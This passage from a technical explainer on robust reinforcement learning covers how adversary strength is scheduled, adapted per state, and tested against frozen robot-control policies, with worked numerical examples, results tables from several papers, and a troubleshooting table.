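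A return threshold shows whether the agent performs well enough against the current adversary, but not how much its return would fall against a slightly stronger one. *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal, 2025) bases its schedule on the size of that fall. The adversary changes the next-state probabilities, and the perturbation radius r is the largest KL divergence it may create at each step.

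Each radius has a Lagrange multiplier β, the rate at which the expected value of the next state falls as the radius grows. It plays the same role as γ² in the game with an energy budget. Suppose the next state is worth 1 or 0 with equal probability. A radius of 0.02 lets the adversary raise the probability of the bad outcome to 0.6, so the expected value falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and β is 2.5. A radius of 0.19 lets it raise that probability to 0.8, and β is 0.7.

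A neural network estimates β for each state and action. The algorithm averages the estimates and updates the radius by

r ← r − λ[Cβ − 2p(r_max − r)],

where r_max is the target radius, λ a step size, and p a pacing weight that the designer chooses. C is the discount factor divided by one minus the discount factor, and it converts a cost per step into a cost over the whole task. The term with p pulls the radius toward its target, and the term with β holds it back when more robustness would be expensive.

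The radius settles where the two terms balance, at r = r_max − Cβ/(2p), which is below the target whenever β is positive. With a discount factor of 0.99, C is 99. If r_max = 1, p = 10 and β = 0.05, the radius settles at about 0.75. The agent's worst-case value is lower at the full radius than at 0.75 by roughly Cβ × 0.25 ≈ 1.2. The convergence theorem of Satheesh and colleagues contains a term of this form, C²β²/(2p) times a correction factor, which doesn't shrink with longer training. A larger p reduces this term but also makes the schedule less responsive to the agent's difficulties.

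The coin-like example also shows that a high β doesn't by itself mean the radius is too large for the agent. For a fixed policy, β is highest at small radii, where the adversary's first small changes do the most damage per unit of divergence.

Satheesh and colleagues compared their schedule with several alternatives on four simulated robots, using three learning algorithms and five random seeds. They report an average gain of 24.1 percent in return under perturbations. The table shows the results for PPO when the robots' physical parameters vary at random by up to 10 percent.

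| Training radius | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Humanoid | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero (ordinary PPO) | 1468 | 1625 | 133 | 1083 |
| Fixed at a high value | 1517 | 477 | 132 | 529 |
| Rises linearly | 1167 | 896 | 147 | 894 |
| Rises when progress stalls | 1219 | 1352 | 138 | 1012 |
| Drawn at random | 1717 | 642 | 144 | 540 |
| Self-paced | 2339 | 2015 | 216 | 1280 |

A fixed high radius cut the return by half or more on Walker2d and Hopper, as an excessively strong adversary would. The linear schedule recovered part of that loss but still did worse than ordinary PPO on three of the four robots. The self-paced schedule had the highest mean on all four, although its 95 percent confidence intervals on HalfCheetah and Hopper overlap those of the next-best method. With DDPG as the learning algorithm, however, the self-paced schedule scored 993 on Hopper, compared with 1217 for a random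 radius.

These tests used random noise, so they don't measure the worst case that the method optimizes. The KL divergence also becomes infinite if the adversary gives any probability to a next state that was impossible under the original model. In the standard versions of these simulated robots, the current state and action fully determine the next state, so a set defined by KL divergence contains only the original model, whatever its radius. The improvement may therefore come from how the networks approximate the worst-case value, not from protection against that set.

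### Adapting the strength to each state

The schedules described so far apply one strength, or one range of strengths, across the whole task at a given stage of training. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the right strength also depends on where the agent is. In their example, an agent has to cross a narrow bridge. In open ground, an adversary can hide almost all of the agent's observations without doing lasting harm, because nearby positions lead to similar futures. On the bridge, the same attack makes crossing almost impossible, even after unlimited training. This is useful if there is another route, because the agent learns to avoid the bridge, but otherwise the attack has to be weaker there.

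They formalize this with a fraction α between 0 and 1, unrelated to the α of the action-robust methods. Let Q₀ be the best return the agent can achieve from a given state and action with no adversary, and let Q_w be the best return it can achieve against the strongest permitted adversary. An attack is α-reward-preserving at that state and action if some policy adapted to the attack can still achieve at least

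Q_w + α(Q₀ − Q_w).

At α = 1 an attack qualifies only if it does not lower the return of a well-adapted agent, and at α = 0 every permitted attack qualifies. If Q₀ is 10 on the bridge, Q_w is 0 and α is 0.6, the adversary may use only attacks under which a return of at least 6 is still achievable. Only the best adapted policy has to achieve that return, so the current agent may score far less while it is learning.

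The value of α also determines when the agent should give up a fast route for a safe one. Suppose the bridge is worth 10 without an adversary and 0 in the worst case, while a detour is worth 8 without an adversary and 5 in the worst case. If the adversary uses its whole allowance, then at α = 0.6 the bridge is worth 6 and the detour 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 5 = 6.8, so the agent should take the detour. At α = 0.8 the values are 8 and 7.4, so it should take the bridge. The detour is worth 5 more in the worst case and 2 less without an adversary, so the two routes are equal when 5(1 − α) = 2α, which gives α ≈ 0.71.

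The designer still needs to choose a sensible maximum radius. If the strongest permitted adversary can reduce the return from every route to the same minimum, the detour has no advantage in the worst case, and the agent prefers the same route as it would with no adversary. Schott and colleagues point out that such training can still teach the agent to recover from disturbances, but not to avoid dangerous places. In a small grid world with a large set of permitted attacks, they found that standard worst-case planning avoided the path to the goal, whereas their version with α = 0.3 reached the goal.

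### Learning how strong each attack may be

In a large problem, no one knows the best returns in the definition. Schott and colleagues replace the best policy with a reference policy, a copy of the agent that follows its learning with a delay. They take the direction of each attack from an existing method and learn only its magnitude η:

1. Train one network to predict the reference policy's return if the current attack has magnitude η and later attacks are reward-preserving.
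2. Train another to predict its return under constant magnitudes, which gives estimates of Q₀ at zero and Q_w at the maximum radius.
3. At each step, check 40 candidate magnitudes and find the largest whose predicted return preserves the fraction α.
4. Draw the actual magnitude from an exponential distribution that exceeds this value only 1 percent of the time.

Step 4 exposes the networks to many magnitudes, but it makes the adversary much milder than the definition allows, because the mean of that distribution is only about 22 percent of the largest permitted magnitude. Schott and colleagues acknowledge that this is conservative and suggest a lower α to compensate. The adversary in their experiments at an α of 0.6 is therefore weaker than the one in the definition at the same α.

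The experiments used one robot, HalfCheetah, with three random seeds and attacks on observations only. The agent first trained for 20 million steps without an adversary and then for 30 million with one. Values of α from 0.3 to 0.7 gave strong results over the whole range of test magnitudes, and 0.6 was best. The agent trained at 0.6 outperformed agents trained with random magnitudes, both at every test magnitude and with no attack.

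Agents trained at a constant magnitude did well against attacks of that size but lost much of their robustness against clearly smaller or larger ones. The one-number drone shows how this can happen. Suppose an adversary always adds exactly 0.5 to the position reading y. The rule u = −(y − 0.5) cancels this shift and holds the drone on its mark. If the adversary disappears, the same rule leaves the drone 0.5 units off, and if the shift grows to 1, the drone is 0.5 units off on the other side. An agent that trains on varying magnitudes can't rely on one fixed correction. This kind of specialization can't occur in the linear game that penalizes the adversary for the size of its disturbance, because a bound on ‖z‖/‖w‖ covers disturbances of every size.

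Some specialists slightly outperformed the reward-preserving agent at particular test magnitudes, but they did worse without an attack or under stronger attacks. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because Schott and colleagues tuned three of its settings (α and two radii) but only one for each alternative, all on the same robot. They leave attacks on the dynamics, such as pushes or changed masses, to future work.

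### Rewarding the adversary for regret

An adversary can also have a goal that doesn't reward it for choosing impossible tasks. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis et al., 2020) proposed PAIRED, a method in which, as Schott and colleagues describe it, a teacher chooses environments that maximize regret. Regret is a second agent's return minus the protagonist's return in the same environment.

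For example, an agent controlling the unstable system with bounded control could score 1 if it keeps the state within the recoverable range and 0 otherwise.

| Maximum wind | Second agent | Protagonist | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An ordinary adversary gains as much from a wind of 1.0, which no agent can withstand, as from one of 0.9, but a regret-based adversary gains nothing from the impossible wind and chooses 0.9. Once the protagonist can handle 0.9, the regret at that setting falls to zero, and the adversary has to look for a harder task that the second agent can still do. Difficulty therefore rises with the protagonist's ability, without a schedule or a return threshold. Maximizing regret also discourages the adversary from using the locked cabinet in the earlier bowl example, because a second agent that tries to open it scores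 worse than a protagonist that does nothing.

The second agent's ability limits the method. If neither agent has learned to withstand a wind of 0.9, the regret there is also zero, so the adversary treats this solvable task like an impossible one. This keeps early training easy, but the protagonist may never train on such winds if the second agent never learns to handle them.

### Does adaptation weaken the worst-case claim?

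A worst-case claim needs a set of disturbances specified independently of the agent. Adaptive training seems to violate this requirement, because an agent that learns badly gets a weaker adversary. A robot trained this way may look robust only because its adversary stayed weak. Wind and sensor faults don't become milder when a robot is struggling, and a sensor may well fail while the robot is halfway across a bridge.

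One reply is that a schedule is a way of reaching a target strength, and the claim should refer to that target. In the drone example at the start of this section, starting at the easier γ² = 4 and lowering it to 3 gave the same controller as designing for 3 directly. No theorem guarantees this for neural networks, but a designer can fix the target in advance and test the finished agent at that strength, ideally against a newly trained adversary, as Reddi and colleagues did.

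The reply works only if training reaches the target strength or testing shows that the agent can withstand it anyway. Several of these methods can stop short of the target. QARL's temperature stays high if the return keeps falling below the threshold, and the self-paced radius settles below its target by design. A designer should therefore report the adversary's strength at the end of training along with the return, since a good return against an adversary that never reached full strength is weak evidence about the intended worst case.

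Reward-preserving attacks need a different justification, because at a fixed α they never build up to the full set of permitted attacks. Leaving out a full-strength attack does no harm where it would make the task impossible, since no policy could have withstood it. But α = 0.6 also excludes attacks that a good policy could survive, such as one that leaves half of the gap between Q_w and Q₀ within reach. The agent encounters such attacks only in the 1 percent of draws that exceed the limit, so any claim about them has to be based on tests at a fixed magnitude.

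## Testing whether the chosen strength was right

A designer can check whether the adversary's strength was right in three steps: compare the assumed disturbance with what the system will plausibly meet, train a new adversary against the finished policy, and repeat that test at other strengths. The comparison comes first because it needs no training and because the later tests mean little if the assumed disturbance is unrealistic.

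### Comparing the assumed disturbance with the expected one

If the disturbance has been measured, the designer can calculate its peak, total energy and average power and compare them with the limit used in training. A limit that matches one of these figures may be far from another. Suppose the wind was recorded for 1,000 steps and pushed with a force of 0.2 throughout, except for one gust of 4. Its total energy is about 56. A force limit of 4 matches the peak, but an adversary that pushes at 4 throughout has a total energy of 16,000, nearly 300 times the recorded amount. An energy limit of 56 matches the total but permits a single gust of 7.5, almost twice the recorded peak.

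Often the designer has a record of how the system behaved but not of the disturbance. Economists have the same problem when they model a saver who distrusts her own forecasts. In *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing with Filtering*, Hansen, Sargent and Wang (2002) describe such a saver with a game in which a disturbance v shifts the mean of the random shocks. A parameter θ, the counterpart of γ², sets the penalty on that shift. The saver's own model has v = 0, and the worst-case model has the v that the adversary chooses under that penalty. Hansen, Sargent and Wang judge which values of θ are reasonable by how easily one could use data to distinguish the two models.

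The detection error probability measures this. A statistician receives a data record of a given length and picks whichever model makes the record more likely. Let p_A be the probability of picking the worst-case model when the nominal model generated the data, and p_B the probability of the opposite mistake. The detection error probability is

p = ½(p_A + p_B).

The detection error probability is ½ when the models are identical and close to 0 when the data almost always reveal the right one. A high value means the worst-case model is reasonable to fear, since past data can't rule it out. A value near zero means the adversary is stronger than past data support. Hansen and Sargent's *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics* (2010) recommends using these probabilities to keep the amount of robustness "empirically plausible".

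For the one-number drone with random noise and γ² = 3, the controller's gain is 0.82. Each step multiplies the offset by 0.18 in the nominal model and by 0.45 under the worst-case wind. The detection error probability is roughly 16 percent after 50 steps of flight, 8 percent after 100 and 2 percent after 200. If a designer wants to guard against every model whose detection error probability is above 10 percent, γ² = 3 is about right after 50 to 100 steps, but too pessimistic after 200 steps without such a wind.

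*Doubts or Variability?*, a QuantEcon lecture based on a 2009 paper by Barillas, Hansen and Sargent, gives a published calibration from asset pricing. Its starting model explains the high returns on shares only if investors have a risk-aversion coefficient of about 50, which many economists find implausible. The 2009 paper reinterprets the coefficient as doubt about the model of consumption growth. With the lecture's discount factor of 0.995, a coefficient of 50 corresponds to θ ≈ 4.1. The worst-case model then lowers mean growth from 0.495 to 0.37 percent per period, a drop of about a quarter of the shocks' standard deviation. With 235 observations, these figures imply a detection error probability of about 3 percent. Requiring 10 percent instead would give θ ≈ 6 and a coefficient of about 34.

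The detection error probability also helps a designer compare different systems, because the same θ can represent different amounts of doubt in each. Hansen and colleagues hold that probability constant while comparing an economy in which people observe both components of their income with one in which they observe only the total. They find that hiding the components adds little to the price of uncertainty. But they suspect that the measure doesn't properly penalize the more complex model, so equal probabilities may not mean equally reasonable doubts.

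The method reveals little about disturbances that could not yet have appeared in the record. Data from a calm summer can't rule out a winter storm, and data from a sensor that nobody has attacked can't show how an attacker would behave. For deliberate attacks, the designer has to estimate what an attacker could physically or electronically change.

### Training a new adversary against the frozen policy

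During training, the protagonist and the adversary change together. A good final return may therefore show only that the protagonist can counter the latest adversary. Freezing the policy removes this ambiguity:

1. Stop all updates to the trained policy.
2. Start a new adversary from random parameters, under the same limit as in training.
3. Train it until the policy's return stops falling.
4. Repeat with other random seeds and learning settings, and keep the lowest return.

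Once the policy is fixed, training a new adversary against it is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The adversary may still learn a poor attack, so the designer should also train one the same way against an agent that was trained without an adversary. If that agent isn't hurt either, the failure to hurt the robust agent is little evidence of its robustness.

The harm a learned adversary causes is only a lower bound on the harm possible. For the one-number drone with k = ½, the true worst-case ratio of cost to disturbance energy is 5. An adversary that has learned only to deliver a single gust reaches 1.67, and one that has learned to blow steadily for ten steps and then stop reaches 4.33. Neither would reveal that the controller fails at γ² = 4.5. For a linear controller, the eigenvalue test for a fixed gain gives the exact answer, but a neural network controlling a robot has no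 comparable test.

Only an exact feasibility test, such as the Riccati test for linear systems, can show that the adversary was too strong for any policy to succeed. A policy's failure on the frozen-policy test doesn't show this, because another policy might succeed. A failed training run doesn't show it either, as with the flat training curves described earlier.

### Varying the strength

The designer can then repeat the frozen-policy test at strengths below and above the training value and plot the lowest return found at each. If the return declines gradually beyond the training value, a moderate underestimate of the disturbance would do moderate harm, but if it drops sharply just beyond that value, the choice of limit matters a great deal. Applying a constant force at several levels, as Lee and Lee did with CoDRA, takes much less computation but tests only one pattern of disturbance.

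The designer can also use the plot to check the adversaries. Every attack permitted under a force limit of 2 is also permitted under a limit of 3, so the true worst-case return can't rise as the limit increases. If the measured return does rise, the adversary trained at the higher limit missed an attack that the one trained at the lower limit found. The designer can correct the plot by replaying each attack at all higher limits.

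Ogunmolu, Gans and Summers (2017), in *Minimax Iterative Dynamic Game*, made an early proposal of this kind with a penalty weight instead of a force limit. The designer lowers the weight, optimizes the adversary again at each value, and records where performance first becomes unacceptable. A policy that stays acceptable down to a lower weight is more robust. (They call the weight γ, but it corresponds to γ².)

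Ogunmolu and colleagues applied the measure to a simulated PR2, a two-armed robot, which had to insert a peg into a slot. The task is hard because contact between the peg and the slot changes the dynamics abruptly. The policy was a neural network, and the cost was the squared distance from the target plus a very small penalty for control effort. They trained the adversary for 11 iterations at each weight. At weights below 1.5, performance deteriorated sharply and the arm missed its target, while the adversary had less effect at higher weights.

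In their second task, a simulated KUKA youBot, a wheeled robot with an arm, had to drive to a goal. They optimized the controller and the adversary together, so the results concern the design method, not the robustness of a frozen policy. At weights from 1.5 to 10, the robot reached the goal smoothly, without the arm vibrations that occurred when they designed the controller with no adversary. Below 1.5 the arm became unsteady, at 0.001 and below the robot's path was also disturbed, and below 0.00001 the optimization settled on a spurious solution. They place the critical weight between 0.1 and 0.001. This threshold depends heavily on what counts as unacceptable, since a designer who can't accept a shaking arm would place it at 1.5.

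Like any fixed penalty weight, the threshold also depends on units. The two tasks measure cost and disturbance differently, so a threshold of 1.5 in both doesn't mean the two robots are equally robust.

### Why a learned sweep is weaker than bisection

Bisection in the linear game relies on a test that is correct, apart from rounding errors, whether γ passes or fails. In a learned sweep, only a failure is conclusive, because the adversary has found a disturbance that makes the policy fail. A pass may mean that the policy is robust or that the adversary has found a poor local solution. Ogunmolu and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their result as an upper bound on the policy's robustness.

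A single false pass can send bisection in the wrong direction. Suppose a designer searches between 2 and 10 for the critical weight of the drone with k = ½, which is 5. The first midpoint, 6, correctly passes. The next, 4, should fail, but it passes because the adversary is limited to single gusts. The search then continues between 2 and 4 and can never return to 5. A grid search takes more tests, but it allows a better adversary to correct the mistake later.

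The two searches also measure different quantities. Bisection over all controllers finds γ*, while a sweep against a frozen policy estimates the counterpart of that policy's own squared norm. In the peg task, even that correspondence is only approximate, because the task is nonlinear and starts away from its target.

### How current work searches for attacks

Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) run an unusually large frozen-policy test in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*. Their adversaries can change each quantity a simulated robot observes by at most a fixed radius at each step. The radius is 0.15 for HalfCheetah, 0.075 for Hopper and 0.05 for Walker2d. They took these radii from earlier studies to keep results comparable. This helps readers compare training methods, but it doesn't show that a real sensor would err by that much.

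The tests use three kinds of learned attack. Robust SARSA (RS) learns to predict the victim's return from its actions and uses the predictions to choose harmful observations. SA-RL trains a policy that outputs the altered observation directly. PA-AD trains a policy that picks a bad action, then calculates the change to the observation that pushes the victim toward that action. Each combination of learning settings and random seed counts as a separate attacker.

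| Attack | Attackers per agent | CPU-hours per agent |
|---|---|---|
| RS | 432 | 172 |
| SA-RL | 600 | 275 |
| PA-AD | 1,296 | 935 |
| Total | 2,328 | 1,382 |

Testing eight training methods on three robots took about 33,168 CPU-hours, or almost four years on a single processor core. That excludes the time spent training the agents and running the additional attacks used to select them. By comparison, training one agent took two to three hours.

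*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026), a companion paper by the same researchers, explains why they use so many attackers. They ran the same 432 PA-AD settings against six agents, each trained with a different defence, and found that the strongest 5 percent of settings overlapped little between agents. An attacker tuned against one agent may therefore be weak against another, and an agent tested against only a few attackers can look robust by chance.

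The table shows returns from the two papers. SA-Reg penalizes a policy for changing its actions when its observations shift slightly. WocaR-RL favours actions with good estimated worst-case returns. PA-ATLA trains the policy against a learned PA-AD adversary. RaC-Radial and RaC-SA treat robustness as a constraint and adjust its weight during training.

| Robot | Training method | No attack | RS | SA-RL | PA-AD |
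|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | WocaR-RL | 5666 | 401 | −89 | 51 |
| HalfCheetah | RaC-Radial | 5903 | 4681 | 3728 | 4510 |
| HalfCheetah | RaC-SA | 4983 | 4802 | 4818 | 4831 |
| Walker2d | SA-Reg | 6129 | 803 | 401 | 591 |
| Walker2d | PA-ATLA | 5781 | 1624 | 4701 | 3736 |
| Walker2d | RaC-Radial | 5585 | 4849 | 4845 | 4644 |

No single kind of attack is strongest in every case. On Walker2d, a designer who tested PA-ATLA only with SA-RL would conclude that it keeps four fifths of its return, but RS, the attack that needs the least computation, reduces the return to less than a third. On HalfCheetah, SA-RL does the most damage to RaC-Radial.

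The test's result also depends on how the designer summarizes returns across attackers. In one comparison of five agents, Andam and colleagues found that the mean and median return over all attackers favoured an agent that some attackers defeated completely. They recommend using the minimum return or the average over the worst few percent of attackers. The percentage chosen can also change the ranking. On Walker2d, their own method beat SA-Reg on the worst 2 percent of attackers but did worse than SA-Reg when the average included more attackers.

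Few designers can test against thousands of attackers. In a test with RS attacks on PA-ATLA agents, random samples of 7 to 56 settings never found a stronger attack than the full grid did, but larger samples came closer. A small random sample can therefore eliminate weak agents early. Andam and colleagues use a similar screen. They discard agents with poor nominal performance, test the rest against 40 RS attackers, and run the full set only on those that remain. They then report the agent that does best under the full set, which makes its score slightly optimistic. A designer can correct for this by testing the chosen agent again with new attackers.

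They also varied the loss of return that the training constraint tolerates, setting it to 10, 20 or 50 percent. Under RS attacks on HalfCheetah, RaC-Radial scored 888, 4680 and 3769 respectively. The 10 percent limit is the strictest robustness requirement, but it gave the worst result, so an agent that fails under attack doesn't necessarily need a stricter training target.

Andam and colleagues prove an upper bound on the harm, which complements these lower bounds. The bound is the average change in the policy's action probabilities under the worst attack, on a scale from 0 to 1, multiplied by 2R/(1 − d)², where R is the largest absolute one-step reward and d is the discount factor. With d = 0.99, the multiplier is 20,000R. The return always lies between −100R and 100R, so no attack can lower it by more than 200R, and the bound is informative only if the average change is below 0.01. It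 is useful as a training objective but usually too loose to certify a finished agent.

### Symptoms and next checks

| Symptom | Likely causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded disturbances exceed the training limit | Adversary too weak | Raise the limit and retrain |
| Detection error probability near zero | Adversary too strong for the evidence | Weaken it, unless the record leaves out rare events or deliberate attacks |
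| Return against the training adversary stays near the minimum | Unsolvable task, unlearnable task, or a poor update schedule | Run an exact feasibility test if a model exists; otherwise start with a weaker adversary |
| Good return against the training adversary, poor return against a new one of equal strength | Policy fitted to one adversary, or a poorly trained adversary | Retrain against several adversaries and test with new ones |
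| No new adversary does much harm | Robust policy, or weak attackers | Attack an agent trained without an adversary, then try other kinds of attack and settings |
| Return drops sharply just above the training strength | Little safety margin | Compare the limit with the records again and train slightly above it |
| Good return at the training magnitude, worse at smaller ones | Policy fitted to one size of disturbance | Train on a range of magnitudes |
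| Measured worst-case return rises with the force limit | Adversaries at the higher limits trained badly | Replay the attacks found at lower limits |
| Low nominal performance, acceptable return under attack | Over-cautious policy | Lower the strength or limit how fast the disturbance can change |
| Low return both with and without an attack | Failed learning | Change the starting policy or schedule before changing the final strength |
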